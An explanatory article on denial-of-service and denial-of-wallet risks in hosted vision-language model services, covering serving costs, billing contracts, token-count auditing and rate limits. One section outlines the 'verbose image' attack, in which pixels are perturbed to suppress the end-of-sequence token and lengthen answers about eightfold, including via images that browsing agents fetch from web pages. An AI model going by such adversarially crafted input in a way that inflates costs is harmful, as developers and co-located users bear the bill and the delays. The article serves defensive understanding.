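# Denial of service and cost exhaustion in hosted multimodal AI services

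## How an image request becomes a cost

A hosted vision-language service accepts an image and a text prompt over the internet and returns text generated by a vision-language model. The model runs on graphics processors (GPUs) that many customers share. Such services usually charge by the token, a unit of text or encoded image; a text token is roughly a word or part of one. Anyone who makes the model write far more than a request needs uses processor time that could have gone to other requests and adds to the bill. Security researchers call this denial of service when it makes the service slow or unavailable, and denial of wallet when the service keeps running but its owner pays for use that nobody wanted.

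An overlong answer can harm four parties. The provider runs the model and its hardware and sells access to it. The developer pays the provider and builds an application on the model. The end user works with that application, usually without paying by the token. A co-located user is another customer whose requests run on the same hardware at the same time. How the answer affects each party depends on how the service processes the request.

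### From upload to first token

Suppose an application lets visitors upload an image and ask a question about it. The application sends both to the provider, whose servers first prepare the image on ordinary processors, for instance by cutting it into tiles. A neural network called a vision encoder then divides the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A second, smaller network converts these lists into visual tokens, which the language model processes along with the question's tokens.

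The number of visual tokens depends on the model's design. In *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, a study of energy use in five small vision-language models, Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that InternVL3, which resizes every picture to one internal size, always produced 265 visual tokens. Qwen2-VL works near the picture's own resolution, and its count rose from 73 for a 224 by 224 pixel picture to 1,033 for an 896 by 896 one.

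The next stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole input (standing instructions, visual tokens and question) in parallel. This keeps the GPU's arithmetic units busy and lets the model process many tokens quickly. Prefill produces the first token of the answer and fills the key-value (KV) cache, an area of GPU memory that holds the intermediate results for every token of a request still in progress. Without this cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire sequence for each new token, as *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains.

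Engineers call the wait up to this point the time to first token. In a multimodal service, it includes image encoding, data transfer between machines, prefill and any queueing along the way (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *EAServe*). An overlong answer delays other users' first tokens mainly by making their requests wait longer in the queue.

### One token at a time

Decoding begins after the first token. The model generates one token per pass, and each pass needs the token before it, so the passes for one answer cannot run in parallel. On every pass, the GPU also has to fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, from memory. It therefore spends most of its time moving data rather than doing arithmetic. *The Cost of Context* (2026) uses this to explain why decoding draws less power than prefill at any moment but lasts much longer.

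*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the serving software vLLM, describes two ways for the generation loop to end. Either the model emits an end-of-sequence token, marking the end of the answer, or the sequence reaches a maximum length. The output cap is the maximum number of tokens a request may generate. The basic loop does not check whether the text is still useful to the person who asked.

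The time per output token is the average gap between tokens during decoding. A complete answer of *N* tokens takes the time to first token plus *N* − 1 times the time per output token. If that gap stays steady, an answer ten times as long takes about ten times as long to decode.

Zhan and colleagues put figures on this. They fitted the total time of a request to a straight-line formula:

time ≈ *a* × input tokens + *b* × output tokens + a fixed overhead

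On a laptop GPU, *b* was between 11 and 39 times as large as *a*, depending on the model. For Gemma-3-4B, the largest of the five, *a* was 0.74 milliseconds, *b* was 12.46 milliseconds and the overhead was 50 milliseconds. With 300 input tokens, the formula gives about 1.5 seconds for an answer of 100 tokens and 12.7 seconds for one of 1,000. Average power hardly changed with the picture or the prompt, so energy use rose roughly in proportion to time.

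The simplest test used the same pictures with different prompts. When prompted to describe a picture, InternVL3-1B generated 398 tokens on average and spent 18 seconds decoding on a small embedded computer. Prompting it to name the main object in one word reduced this to 3 tokens and 0.07 seconds. Prefill took 1.8 seconds in both cases, and energy per request fell from 291 joules to 28. Output length matters less for models like Qwen2.5-VL when pictures are large, because prefill can then take as long as decoding.

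These models had at most a few billion parameters and handled one request at a time, conditions far from those of a commercial service. But the imbalance between the stages also appears on server hardware. In *A Matter of Stages*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave encoding, prefill and decoding one GPU each and sent an eight-billion-parameter model four requests a second, drawn from real users' conversations about images. The encoding GPU was busy 6.7% of the time, the prefill GPU 21.3%, and the decoding GPU almost constantly. In a service arranged this way, extra output adds work to the stage with the least spare capacity.

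### Memory held until the last token

A request also occupies memory, and it keeps taking more. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give the size of one request's KV cache in bytes as

2 × *L* × *H* × *D* × *S* × *b*

where *L* is the number of layers in the model, *H* the number of key-value heads in each layer (parallel parts of the mechanism that relates tokens to one another), *D* the length of each head's vectors, *S* the number of tokens so far and *b* the bytes per stored number. The 2 is there because the cache stores a key and a value for each token. A model built like Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, 8 such heads and vectors of length 128, and at two bytes per number that comes to 320 KiB for every token. An answer of 100 tokens adds about 31 MiB to the cache. An answer of 4,000 tokens adds about 1.2 GiB.

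The service cannot reclaim this memory partway through a request without a penalty, because every new token refers to all the earlier ones. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (2026) models a request's memory use as peaking at its last token and then dropping to zero. The service may not know in advance when the last token will come, so a request that fits when it is admitted may no longer fit several hundred tokens later. The usual remedy is to evict a request from memory and recompute its cache afterwards. Some systems now keep a cache after the answer ends, in case a follow-up question can reuse it. They can reclaim this space without interrupting an answer, and *Rethinking KV Cache Eviction for Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) describes how they do so when capacity runs short.

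All this makes "in proportion to output length" slightly too kind to long answers. With a prompt of *S* tokens and an answer of *T* tokens, Li and colleagues count the cached tokens that the model reads over the whole of decoding as

*TS* + *T*(*T* − 1)/2

While the answer is much shorter than the prompt, the first term dominates and the total grows almost linearly with the answer's length. For a long answer, the second term dominates, and doubling the length can nearly quadruple the reading. The same sum also describes the request's memory use, added up over every step in which it holds memory.

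The effect is measurable on shared server GPUs. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the text model Qwen 3 32B on ordinary conversation and on problem-solving with step-by-step reasoning. Problem-solving produced 11 times as many output tokens per response (7,035 against 627) but used 23 times the energy (2,192 joules against 95). The longer answers filled more memory, so the GPU could process at most 128 requests at once instead of 512, which made it less energy-efficient. Even when both tasks ran with 128 requests at once, each token of the longer answers took about 1.5 times as much energy. The tasks differed in more than length, so the ratio may not hold for other workloads, but it suggests that a straight line fitted to requests run one at a time underestimates energy use on a busy service.

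### Who can be hurt

The provider loses GPU time and electricity that no customer's payment covers, and hardware capacity that it could have sold to somebody else. The developer gets a larger bill if the contract charges for output. End users may wait longer, or get an error when the application has run out of money or allowance. A co-located user, who has no connection with the inflated request, may also find that answers start later, arrive more slowly or fail.

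*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that provoke excessive generation, divides the harm more coarsely, between providers and users. Providers suffer lower throughput and higher operating costs, and users suffer delay, unreliable service and higher charges. "Users" here covers both the developer who pays for the service and the end user who waits for an answer. The distinction matters because a measure can protect the developer's budget by refusing the end user an answer. The survey also describes a disruption that involved no attacker. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 model, heavy traffic and the unexpectedly large amount of computation needed for the model's long reasoning together used up the available computing capacity and disrupted the service.

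### From denial of service to denial of wallet

A classic denial-of-service attack sends more requests than the target's fixed capacity can handle. In the distributed form that MITRE's *Endpoint Denial of Service* describes, the requests come from so many machines that each needs to send only a little traffic. Legitimate users notice when the target's capacity runs out.

Cloud computing loosened that limit. A customer who rents servers by use can add more when traffic rises, so a flood of false requests may leave the website working but increase the customer's bill. The security specialist Christofer Hoff called this "economic denial of sustainability". *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (Dorsett, Mann and colleagues, 2025) dates the term to 2008, though it gives his name as Hoffman. In a mailing-list discussion that Cohen opened with *Cloud Attack*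 (2009), several participants objected that the problem was older than the cloud, and one recalled pranksters who had jammed companies' toll-free numbers by advertising them as free sex lines. Hoff agreed that the problem was not particularly new, but he worried that most businesses lacked the means of a Yahoo or an Amazon to detect such abuse and expected their provider to deal with it.

Another participant in that discussion pointed out that Google and Yahoo counted losses from fraudulent clicks on the advertisements they sold as a cost of doing business, but that Amazon had not accepted the equivalent risk for its rented servers, so its customers had to protect themselves.

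The term "denial of wallet" came into use with serverless computing, in which a developer uploads small functions and the cloud company runs each one on demand, billing for the time it takes. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021), in *Denial of Wallet*, defined the attack as deliberately triggering such functions, continually and in large numbers, until the victim runs out of money. They knew of no publicly recorded case at the time. They reasoned that an attacker could trigger more functions or make each one run longer, for example by submitting text patterns that take a search routine an extremely long time to evaluate, or by uploading very large images. They also noted that time limits and request limits cap the bill, but an attacker who uses up the allowance denies the service to everyone else.

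Some writers still reserve the term for serverless functions, as *Rethinking Denial-of-Service* (2025) does. But the same reasoning applies to AI models. In the same year as Kelly and colleagues' paper, a programmer warned in a blog post, *Non-Obvious Denial of Service* (2021), that when an application calls an expensive service such as OpenAI's GPT-3 model, an attacker can spend a little on web requests and force the owner to spend much more. When the model is priced per token, a longer answer costs more, just as a longer running time does for a serverless function.

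### Verbose images

A verbose image is a picture that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a vision-language model writes a much longer answer to it. Gao, Bai and colleagues introduced the technique in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images* (2024), after observing that energy use and delay rise roughly in line with output length. Their method changes the pixels in many small steps, within a fixed limit on the total change. Each step lowers the probability of the end-of-sequence token at every position in the answer. Two further objectives make the wording less predictable and more varied, to keep the text from returning to its normal course. On four open models, the altered pictures produced answers about eight times as long as the originals did. Computing the steps requires full access to the model's internals (white-box access), but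 a customer of a hosted service can normally see only what the service returns (black-box access).

That difference in access affects whether verbose images are a practical way to harm a commercial service or mainly a laboratory result. The other question is who pays for a long answer, and it applies equally when the cause is an ordinary prompt or a software fault.

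## Who is billed for an inflated answer

An inflated answer uses roughly the same GPU time whoever requests it, but the customer's contract determines who pays for that time. Customers use vision-language models in five main ways: they pay by the token, pay a flat subscription, use a free tier or trial, reserve capacity in advance, or download an open model and run it themselves.

### Five contracts and an extra 1,000 tokens

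Developers whose software sends requests through a provider's API usually pay the provider by the token, so they pay for an inflated answer, while the end user loses only time. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed output at $0.50 per million tokens for its small model Claude Haiku 5.5, $10 for Sonnet 5.5 and $40 for Fable 5.2. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed prices from $0.50 for GPT-6 Luna to $50 for GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, an extra 1,000 tokens cost the developer between a twentieth of a cent and five cents.

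The developer also pays for the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Google includes these "thinking tokens" in the output price of its Gemini models. An image that made the model reason for longer would raise the bill even if the visible answer stayed short.

When a developer buys Claude models through Amazon's cloud marketplace, Amazon sends the invoice. Anthropic converts the token charges into units worth one cent each and reports the total to Amazon every hour. Amazon's invoice shows these charges as a single line, so the developer has to check the breakdown in Anthropic's console to find out whether longer answers caused a rise in the bill.

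Under a flat subscription, the extra 1,000 tokens add nothing to the fee, so the provider absorbs the cost of generating them. The subscriber waits longer and, if the plan limits use, reaches the limit sooner. Some subscriptions are no longer flat. OpenAI publishes per-token rates for models in ChatGPT, and where those rates apply, a longer answer costs the customer more. Singh (2026) writes in *AI companies must watch out for freeloaders burning tokens for free* that Lovable, whose AI tool builds software, began with subscriptions and now charges by token consumption once a customer exceeds the plan's allowance. Singh is an executive at Stripe, which handles Lovable's payments. Past that allowance, the customer pays for a long answer instead of Lovable.

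Whoever offers free use pays for it. Google's free tier includes input and output tokens for certain models, so Google bears the cost and the user loses only part of a limited allowance. When a developer offers a free trial of an application built on someone else's model, the developer still owes the provider for every token. Singh points out that the developer does not recover that cost if the trial user never becomes a customer.

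Large customers can reserve capacity, which Google sells as "provisioned throughput". The customer pays in advance for a fixed processing rate, so extra tokens within that rate don't change anyone's bill, but they use up capacity. Suppose a developer has reserved enough for 1,000 captions a minute at 100 tokens each. If 5% of the captions grow to 1,000 tokens, the average rises to 145 tokens and the same capacity yields about 690 captions a minute. Depending on the contract, the remaining requests wait, fail or are billed per token.

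A developer who runs an open model is also its provider, and pays for hardware and electricity instead of tokens. The electricity is cheap. At the rate that Chung and colleagues measured for Qwen 3 32B's step-by-step reasoning, 1,000 tokens use about 312 joules, which costs roughly a thousandth of a cent at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Hardware costs far more, but a rented GPU costs the same per hour whether idle or busy. Long answers therefore don't add much to the developer's bill unless the developer has to rent another GPU to handle them, though they do make end users wait longer.

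### Who supplied the image

A provider charges the account that sent the request, regardless of who made the image. An attacker who uses their own pay-per-token account therefore mainly harms themselves. Wasting a billion output tokens on GPT-6.1 Sol, at $10 per million, would cost them $10,000, paid to OpenAI. The attack could still slow other users on the same hardware if it were busy, but the provider would be paid in full for the wasted tokens.

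The attacker does better as an end user of somebody else's application, because the requests are billed to the developer's account. The same billion tokens cost the developer $10,000, while the attacker only has to send the requests, a million of them if each adds 1,000 tokens. An application that charges by use removes most of this advantage, because the attacker pays too. The developer may even profit if the application's price includes a margin over the provider's.

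Some applications, such as tools that describe web images for blind readers and AI agents that browse for a user, fetch images that neither the developer nor the end user chose. Anthropic bills screenshots from its browsing tools as image input, so whatever appears on a web page can enter the request. Someone who posts a verbose image needs no account with the provider or the application and sends no requests, but cannot control how often an application fetches the image or which model processes it. The developer cannot solve the problem by blocking the end user whose request triggered the fetch, since that user did nothing wrong.

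| Contract | Account holder supplies the image | An end user or third party supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per token | The account holder pays for their own long answer | The developer pays; the end user waits |
| Flat subscription | The subscriber uses up allowance; the provider bears the computing cost | The same, when an assistant fetches a stranger's image |
| Free tier | The account holder uses up allowance; the provider bears the computing cost | The provider bears the computing cost; the application may stop working for all its end users |
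| Reserved capacity | The customer has less room for its own requests | The developer's other end users wait or get errors |
| Self-hosted model | The developer loses capacity and a little electricity | The same, and other end users wait |

With a flat subscription or free tier, an attacker can raise the provider's costs from their own account, but the usage allowance limits how much. In most other cases, the attacker has to get an image into an application that someone else pays for.

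### Calculating the extra bill

For output billed by the token, the extra charge is

extra bill = inflated requests × extra tokens per request × output price per token

Suppose a shop uses a model to caption 100,000 product photographs supplied by its sellers. At 100 tokens per caption and $15 per million output tokens, the job uses 10 million output tokens and costs $150. If 5% of the photographs, or 5,000, make the model write 1,000 tokens instead of 100, they add 4.5 million tokens and $67.50 to the shop's bill.

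Fifteen dollars is the price that Anthropic's *Pricing* gives for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, and that OpenAI's *Pricing* gave in September 2026 for GPT-5.4. Many newer models cost less, though the most capable ones cost more:

| Model | Output price per million tokens | 100,000 normal captions | Extra bill if 5% inflate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $5 | $2.25 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $5 | $50 | $22.50 |
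| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | $10 | $100 | $45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | $15 | $150 | $67.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $20 | $200 | $90 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $400 | $180 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $500 | $225 |

The output charge rises by 45% in every row. More generally, if a fraction *f* of the answers become *k* times as long, the output charge grows by a factor of 1 + *f*(*k* − 1). Gao and colleagues made answers roughly eight times as long on open models. At that length, an attacker who replaced 5% of the images would add about 35% to the output charge, and one who replaced every image would multiply it by about eight.

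The whole bill rises by a smaller percentage, because the developer also pays for input. If each photograph and its instructions came to 1,000 tokens, the input for the job would cost $300 at Sonnet 4.6's price of $3 per million tokens. The inflated answers would then raise the total from $450 to $517.50, or by 15%.

The calculation assumes that each answer appears in only one request. But a chat application typically resends the whole conversation with each new question, so the provider charges for earlier answers again as input. On Sonnet 5.5, where input costs a fifth as much as output, five further questions would double the cost of the extra tokens. Caching, in which the provider stores text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it, removes most of that increase. Anthropic charges $0.10 per million cached tokens on Sonnet 5.5, instead of the usual $2. Anthropic also halves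 the output price for batch jobs whose results can wait, which would suit the shop, and doubles it for a faster version of Opus 5.5.

The amount of text in a token can also change between models. Anthropic's newer models use a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and Anthropic estimates that it produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. A caption of 100 tokens on Sonnet 4.6 would come to about 130 on Sonnet 5.5. The token price drops by a third, from $15 to $10, but the shop's bill for the same captions would drop by only about 13%, from $150 to around $130.

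These sums are small for a business, so a damaging attack needs a lot of traffic. At $10 per million tokens, an image that adds 1,000 tokens to an answer costs the victim one cent, and a loss of $10,000 takes a million inflated answers. The same loss takes 200,000 answers on GPT-6 Astra and 20 million on GPT-6 Luna. A small developer would notice the damage sooner than a large one, and an application that makes several model calls for each image would multiply the loss.

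Developers may also find out about the charges late. Mozilla.ai points out in its blog post *Who Cares About LLM costs?* that a user who pastes in a long document, or software that retries after a malformed response, can multiply the cost of a request without any change to the application's code, and that cloud billing systems sometimes report spending weeks later. Mozilla.ai offers a tool for managing such costs, so it has an interest in giving this warning, but the delay matters for any attack that works by accumulating small charges. Spending caps can stop the accumulation, but they do so by refusing requests.

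### Liability, disputes and refunds

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes a business customer "responsible for all activities that occur under its Account". This expressly includes the activities of end users who reach the model through the customer's application, with no exception for hostile users. A separate clause makes the customer responsible for all input. The developer, as the customer, is therefore responsible for an image that an end user uploads, and very probably for one that the application fetches. OpenAI (2026) kept the sentence about accounts in its version for government buyers, which the US General Services Administration approved in April 2026.

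Anthropic's business terms lead to the same result. The customer is "responsible for fees incurred by its account", and Anthropic may require payment in advance. A 2025 version for US government buyers also makes the customer responsible for "all activity under its account".

OpenAI's fees are "non-refundable except as required by law" or where the agreement specifically permits a refund. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, found the same wording in the version dated January 1, 2026, and had recorded no change by its last capture in October. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) make all sales of prepaid credits final, and unused credits normally expire after a year.

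A customer who thinks an invoice is wrong has thirty days from its date to contact OpenAI, and must pay the undisputed part in the meantime. OpenAI can charge 1.5% a month if that part is paid late. The wording seems to let the customer withhold the disputed amount, but this is little help to someone who has paid in advance. Disputes that cannot be settled informally go to binding arbitration. OpenAI can correct pricing mistakes even after it has issued an invoice or received payment, with no stated deadline.

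OpenAI warrants that its service will conform in all material respects to its documentation. If a software fault made a model write past a documented limit, a developer disputing the charge could argue that OpenAI had broken this warranty. The case is weaker for a verbose image, because the service accepted a valid picture, generated text and counted the tokens as it was supposed to. OpenAI could still refund the charge, but the developer could not rely on it doing so.

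The agreement also limits each side's total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. That limit does not apply to fees the customer owes, so it does not cap the bill for an attack. Neither side can normally claim lost profits from the other. A developer whose application became too slow to use would therefore have trouble recovering lost sales from OpenAI.

The developer could also be liable for indirect losses under a clause that forbids customers to disrupt the service or permit their end users to do so. The usual exclusion of such losses does not protect a customer who breaches this rule. It is arguable whether a few thousand overlong captions amount to disruption, and whether a developer who did not know about them "permitted" it. OpenAI can also suspend a customer's access for violating the agreement, or to stop a security emergency.

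Individual subscribers get similar terms. Anthropic holds them responsible for all activity under their accounts. According to consumer terms archived by ConductAtlas, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI refunds payments by default, though both make exceptions where the law requires it. This matters less under a flat fee, because a long answer does not increase the payment. A subscriber who loses part of an allowance to a verbose image would get less use out of a service they had already paid for.

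### What the provider gains or loses

Per-token pricing creates an awkward incentive. When a developer's captions grow tenfold, the provider sells ten times as much output. Its gain from the extra tokens is roughly

extra tokens × (price − running cost) − revenue from displaced requests − refunds

When the hardware has spare capacity, only the first term matters. In the captioning example, the shop pays $67.50 for 4.5 million extra tokens. At the energy per token that Chung and colleagues measured for Qwen 3 32B, the electricity to generate them would cost about six cents. A large commercial model may well use several times as much energy, and the provider also has to recover its hardware and development costs. But it owes most of those costs whether or not the shop's captions are too long, so nearly all of the $67.50 is additional income.

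The provider gains less from an inflated answer when its hardware is full, because each extra token displaces one that another customer would have bought, perhaps at the same price. Long answers also take up memory that other requests need, so the provider can end up selling fewer tokens in total, and its other customers get slower service. If it also refunds the inflated charge, it earns nothing from the capacity that the extra tokens used.

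Under flat subscriptions and free tiers, by contrast, the provider pays for every unnecessary token and earns nothing extra from it. Companies such as Google and OpenAI offer these plans as well as selling by the token, so they have good reason to prevent needlessly long answers. They also want to keep their API customers, who can move to a competitor after an unexpectedly large bill. But when a developer pays by the token, a provider with idle hardware loses little, at least at first, if it fails to notice that somebody has inflated the developer's answers.

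### Checking the token count

The same incentive raises doubt about the count. OpenAI charges for usage-based services according to "the usage calculated by OpenAI", and its credit terms make the customer "solely responsible for verifying" that the company has deducted the right amount. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that customers often have no reliable way to check.

A developer who receives the whole answer can at least count its tokens if the tokenizer is public. But the same text can have more than one token count, because a model can write a word as one token or as several shorter ones. A provider could therefore report the longer sequence when the model had produced the shorter one.

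*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a statistical check for this kind of misreporting. A trusted third party with access to the model estimates how many tokens the model uses on average to write a given text, and compares that with what the provider reports. In experiments with several model families and misreporting methods, the auditor reliably identified a dishonest provider after about 70 queries. Under certain conditions, the method is mathematically guaranteed to detect misreporting and, with high probability, not to accuse an honest provider. The practical obstacle is access to the model. An auditor can download an open model that a hosting company serves, but would need the cooperation of OpenAI or Anthropic to audit one of theirs.

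Hidden reasoning is harder to check, because the customer pays for text that the provider does not show. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three auditing methods from other researchers by acting as a provider that wanted to overcharge, and found a way to evade each one.

Under the first method, CoIn, the provider divides its hidden reasoning into blocks of 256 tokens and submits cryptographic fingerprints that would reveal any later change. An auditor then inspects a sample of the blocks and scores how closely their meaning fits the answer. The fingerprints prove that the blocks have not changed since submission, but not that the model wrote them while answering the question. Hoque and colleagues inserted copies of genuine blocks, which raised the reported count by 550% on average without detection. Rejecting blocks with identical fingerprints barely helped,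 because adding a few tokens to each copy gave it a new fingerprint, and the overcount was still 537%. Repeating the entire reasoning text raised the average to 1,469%, enough to turn a correct bill of $100 into one of about $1,569.

PALACE, the second method, uses only the question and the answer to estimate how many reasoning tokens the answer should have needed, and flags a reported count that is far from the estimate. The provider writes the answer, so it can influence the estimate. Adding the word "boxed" to the end of the answer raised the estimate by 82 tokens on average. An auditor could remove such odd endings, but using a separate model to rewrite the answer in a longer style still raised the estimate by 30%. A provider that did this could also charge for the longer answer. PALACE is trained on data that the provider supplies, and in that setting the overcount reached 247%.

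The third was a statistical auditor like the one *Auditing Pay-Per-Token* describes, in a setting where the customer can read all the reasoning. Hoque and colleagues overstated some counts and understated others, which kept the overall pattern below the auditor's alarm threshold while adding a net 50.85% to the total. This result is the most relevant to an ordinary caption because it depends only on the ambiguity in how text divides into tokens.

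The experiments show what a dishonest provider could get away with under these audits, but they are not evidence that any company overcharges its customers. If a developer's bill rises suddenly because the captions have grown, the developer can read them, find the images responsible and block further copies. If only the count of hidden reasoning tokens has grown, the developer may not be able to tell from the invoice whether an image provoked more reasoning or the provider reported a false count.

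Hoque and colleagues conclude that a sound audit needs evidence the provider does not control. A protected part of the processor could sign a record of the computation as it happens, a cryptographic proof could show that the model generated the tokens, or an independent party could run the request again. Without such evidence, a developer who disputes an invoice has to rely largely on the provider's own figures.

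## How caps and quotas move the loss

A developer who cannot count on a refund can still limit in advance what an inflated answer may cost. Beyond that limit, the loss takes another form, such as a truncated answer or an error message, or falls on someone else. The limit does not reduce the cost of generating each token.

| Limit | What it bounds | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Output cap | Tokens in one answer | The developer pays up to the cap; the end user gets a truncated answer |
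| Timeout | How long the application waits for an answer | The end user gets an error; the developer may still pay for the tokens |
| Requests per minute | The number of requests, whatever their length | The developer pays for long answers; end users above the limit get errors |
| Tokens per minute | The amount of text per minute | Other end users of the same application get errors |
| Per-user quota | One end user's consumption | That end user loses access |
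| Prepaid credit | Money already paid in | Every end user loses the service when the credit runs out |
| Budget alert | Nothing | The developer pays |
| Hard spending cap | Spending in a month | Every end user loses the service until the developer raises the cap or the month ends |

### The worst case

A developer who limits both the number of requests and the length of answers can calculate the most that an attacker could spend:

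maximum cost = requests allowed × (input tokens × input price + output cap × output price)

An application that accepts 60 requests a minute can send 86,400 in a day. With an output cap of 1,000 tokens per request, the answers total at most 86.4 million tokens, which cost $1,296 at the captioning example's price of $15 per million. With a cap of 65,000 tokens, the maximum is 5.6 billion tokens and about $84,000. In both cases, input would add about $259 a day at 1,000 tokens per request and $3 per million.

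The larger figure requires the service to generate 3.9 million tokens a minute for one customer. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists standard maximums for Claude Sonnet 4.6 of 400,000 to 2 million output tokens a minute, depending on the customer's tier. At $15 per million output tokens, those limits reduce the daily ceiling to between $8,640 and $43,200. The attacker would also need images that keep the model writing up to the cap.

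A developer who doesn't set an output cap can get a very high one by default. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to other companies' models through Bedrock. If a developer using Bedrock doesn't specify a cap, the model's own maximum applies. AWS re:Post's *TPM RPM quota monitoring dashboard for Amazon Bedrock* gives that maximum as 64,000 tokens for Claude Sonnet.

Lowering the cap does little harm when normal answers are short. In the captioning job, 5,000 inflated captions added $67.50 to the shop's bill. A cap of 200 tokens would have reduced that to $7.50, but it would also have cut off any legitimate caption longer than that. Choosing a cap is harder for an application that answers open questions about pictures, because some of its legitimate answers are as long as the inflated ones.

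A timeout saves money less reliably. It helps only if the provider stops generating when the application stops waiting, and the developer may still owe for the tokens already produced. Providers differ in how they charge for failed requests. Google promises in *Billing* not to charge for tokens when a request fails with a 400 or 500 error, although the request still counts against the quota. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, warns that the error code alone does not determine whether a customer is charged.

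An application that resends a verbose image after a timeout may pay for a second long answer. OpenAI's *Rate limits* warns developers about nested retries, in which both the application and OpenAI's client library repeat failed requests. If the application makes three attempts and the library tries each one three times, a single image leads to nine requests.

### Why counting requests is not enough

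A limit on requests per minute counts a 10-token answer the same as a 65,000-token one. Such a limit works well against a flood of ordinary requests, which is the use described in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* from the security organization OWASP. It does nothing to stop an attacker who sends the usual number of requests but makes each one expensive.

Most providers therefore also limit tokens, but they count them differently, and the counting method determines whether an inflated answer uses more of the limit.

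OpenAI counts the output cap or an estimate based on the request's length, whichever is larger, against the developer's rate limit. An answer that grows from 100 to 1,000 tokens under the same cap therefore uses no more of the limit. The developer's other requests still get through, and the extra cost appears only on the bill.

Anthropic limits input and output separately, and counts output tokens as the model produces them, regardless of the output cap. On the lowest standard tier, Sonnet 5.5 may produce 400,000 tokens a minute for one customer, enough for 4,000 captions of 100 tokens but only 400 captions of 1,000. Once inflated captions have used up the allowance, the developer's other requests fail until it refills. The end users who get those errors may have uploaded ordinary pictures.

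Google counts only input in its tokens-per-minute limit for Gemini. A verbose image normally has as many input tokens as the original picture, so this limit does not restrain it. Google also has spend-based limits that can, because they restrict how much a customer can spend in any ten minutes. The limit is $10 on the lowest paid tier and $200 on the highest. Copies of Google's documentation disagree about the middle tier: one gives $50 and another $200. Whether the limit applies depends on the customer's billing history. According to Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini API documentation updates* (2026), Google added the section on spend-based limits to its documentation on June 23, 2026.

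AWS combines these approaches. On Bedrock's main endpoint, the web address that receives applications' requests, AWS deducts the input and the full output cap from the customer's quota at the start, then corrects the deduction as the model writes. According to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, in the edition for its European cloud, each output token of a Claude model counts as 5, 10 or 15 tokens, depending on the version. At a rate of 5, a request with 1,000 input tokens uses 1,500 tokens of quota if the answer is 100 tokens long, and 6,000 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Inflating the answer therefore quadruples quota use, while billable tokens rise from 1,100 to 2,000 because the customer pays only for actual tokens.

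Bedrock also has a newer endpoint with no limit on requests per minute. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, generation there stops mid-answer when the account reaches its output quota. One end user's inflated answer can therefore use up the quota and cut off another user's ordinary answer.

Providers normally apply these limits to the developer's whole account or to a project within it, and do not divide the allowance among the application's end users. OpenAI advises developers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user and to block or review anyone who exceeds it.

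If each end user may submit 50 images a day, with output capped at 1,000 tokens per image, one account can cost the developer at most 75 cents a day in output at $15 per million tokens. An attacker would need 1,728 accounts to reach the $1,296 worst case. Opening that many is hard if each account requires a payment card, but fairly easy if it requires only an email address. When an application fetches images from the web, an attacker's images also use up the quota of any user who visits the page containing them.

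### Stopping the service or paying the bill

The limits above slow spending. To stop it, a developer needs a hard spending cap or a prepaid balance that does not refill.

OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes two options. A spend alert notifies the developer and lets requests continue. A hard limit makes requests fail once recorded spending reaches the chosen amount. All requests, including retries, then fail until the next monthly cycle unless the developer raises or removes the limit.

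A hard cap turns denial of wallet into denial of service, because an attacker can shut down the application for everyone by spending the rest of the month's budget. At $15 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs 1.5 cents, so about 33,000 requests use up a $500 budget. At 60 requests a minute, that takes a little over nine hours. If this happens on the first day of the month, the developer must either pay more or leave the application closed for about four weeks.

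A low output cap also helps against this outage. If answers could reach 65,000 tokens, about 513 requests would exhaust the same budget.

A developer who wants to limit the financial loss will set the cap just above normal spending, but this makes it easier for an attacker to shut down the application. If ordinary traffic uses $400 of a $500 cap, the attacker needs only about 6,700 inflated answers to use up the rest. A higher cap makes an outage less likely but allows a larger bill.

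When one application exhausts a shared limit, others can also stop working. If a prepaid balance with Google reaches zero, every API key in every project on that billing account stops working at once. An attack on a company's free demonstration could therefore disable its paid product if both use the same account. Separate caps for each project reduce this risk, provided the demonstration reaches its cap before it empties the shared balance.

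An alert or an automatic top-up keeps the service running but doesn't limit the bill. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, retells a Fortune report about Branden Jenkins, the head of the billing company Maxio. Jenkins had given an AI agent a prepaid balance that charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, and he discovered that the agent had spent about $1,000 over the weekend. Churchill, whose own firm gives every job a fixed token budget, argues that only an empty balance would have stopped the agent. Jenkins thought the efficiency was worth an occasional surprise charge of that size.

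Both positions can be reasonable. A business that earns $5,000 a day through its application would lose more from a one-day outage than from a day of worst-case charges, $1,296, so it should probably keep paying while it looks for the cause. A hobbyist whose application earns nothing should prefer the outage.

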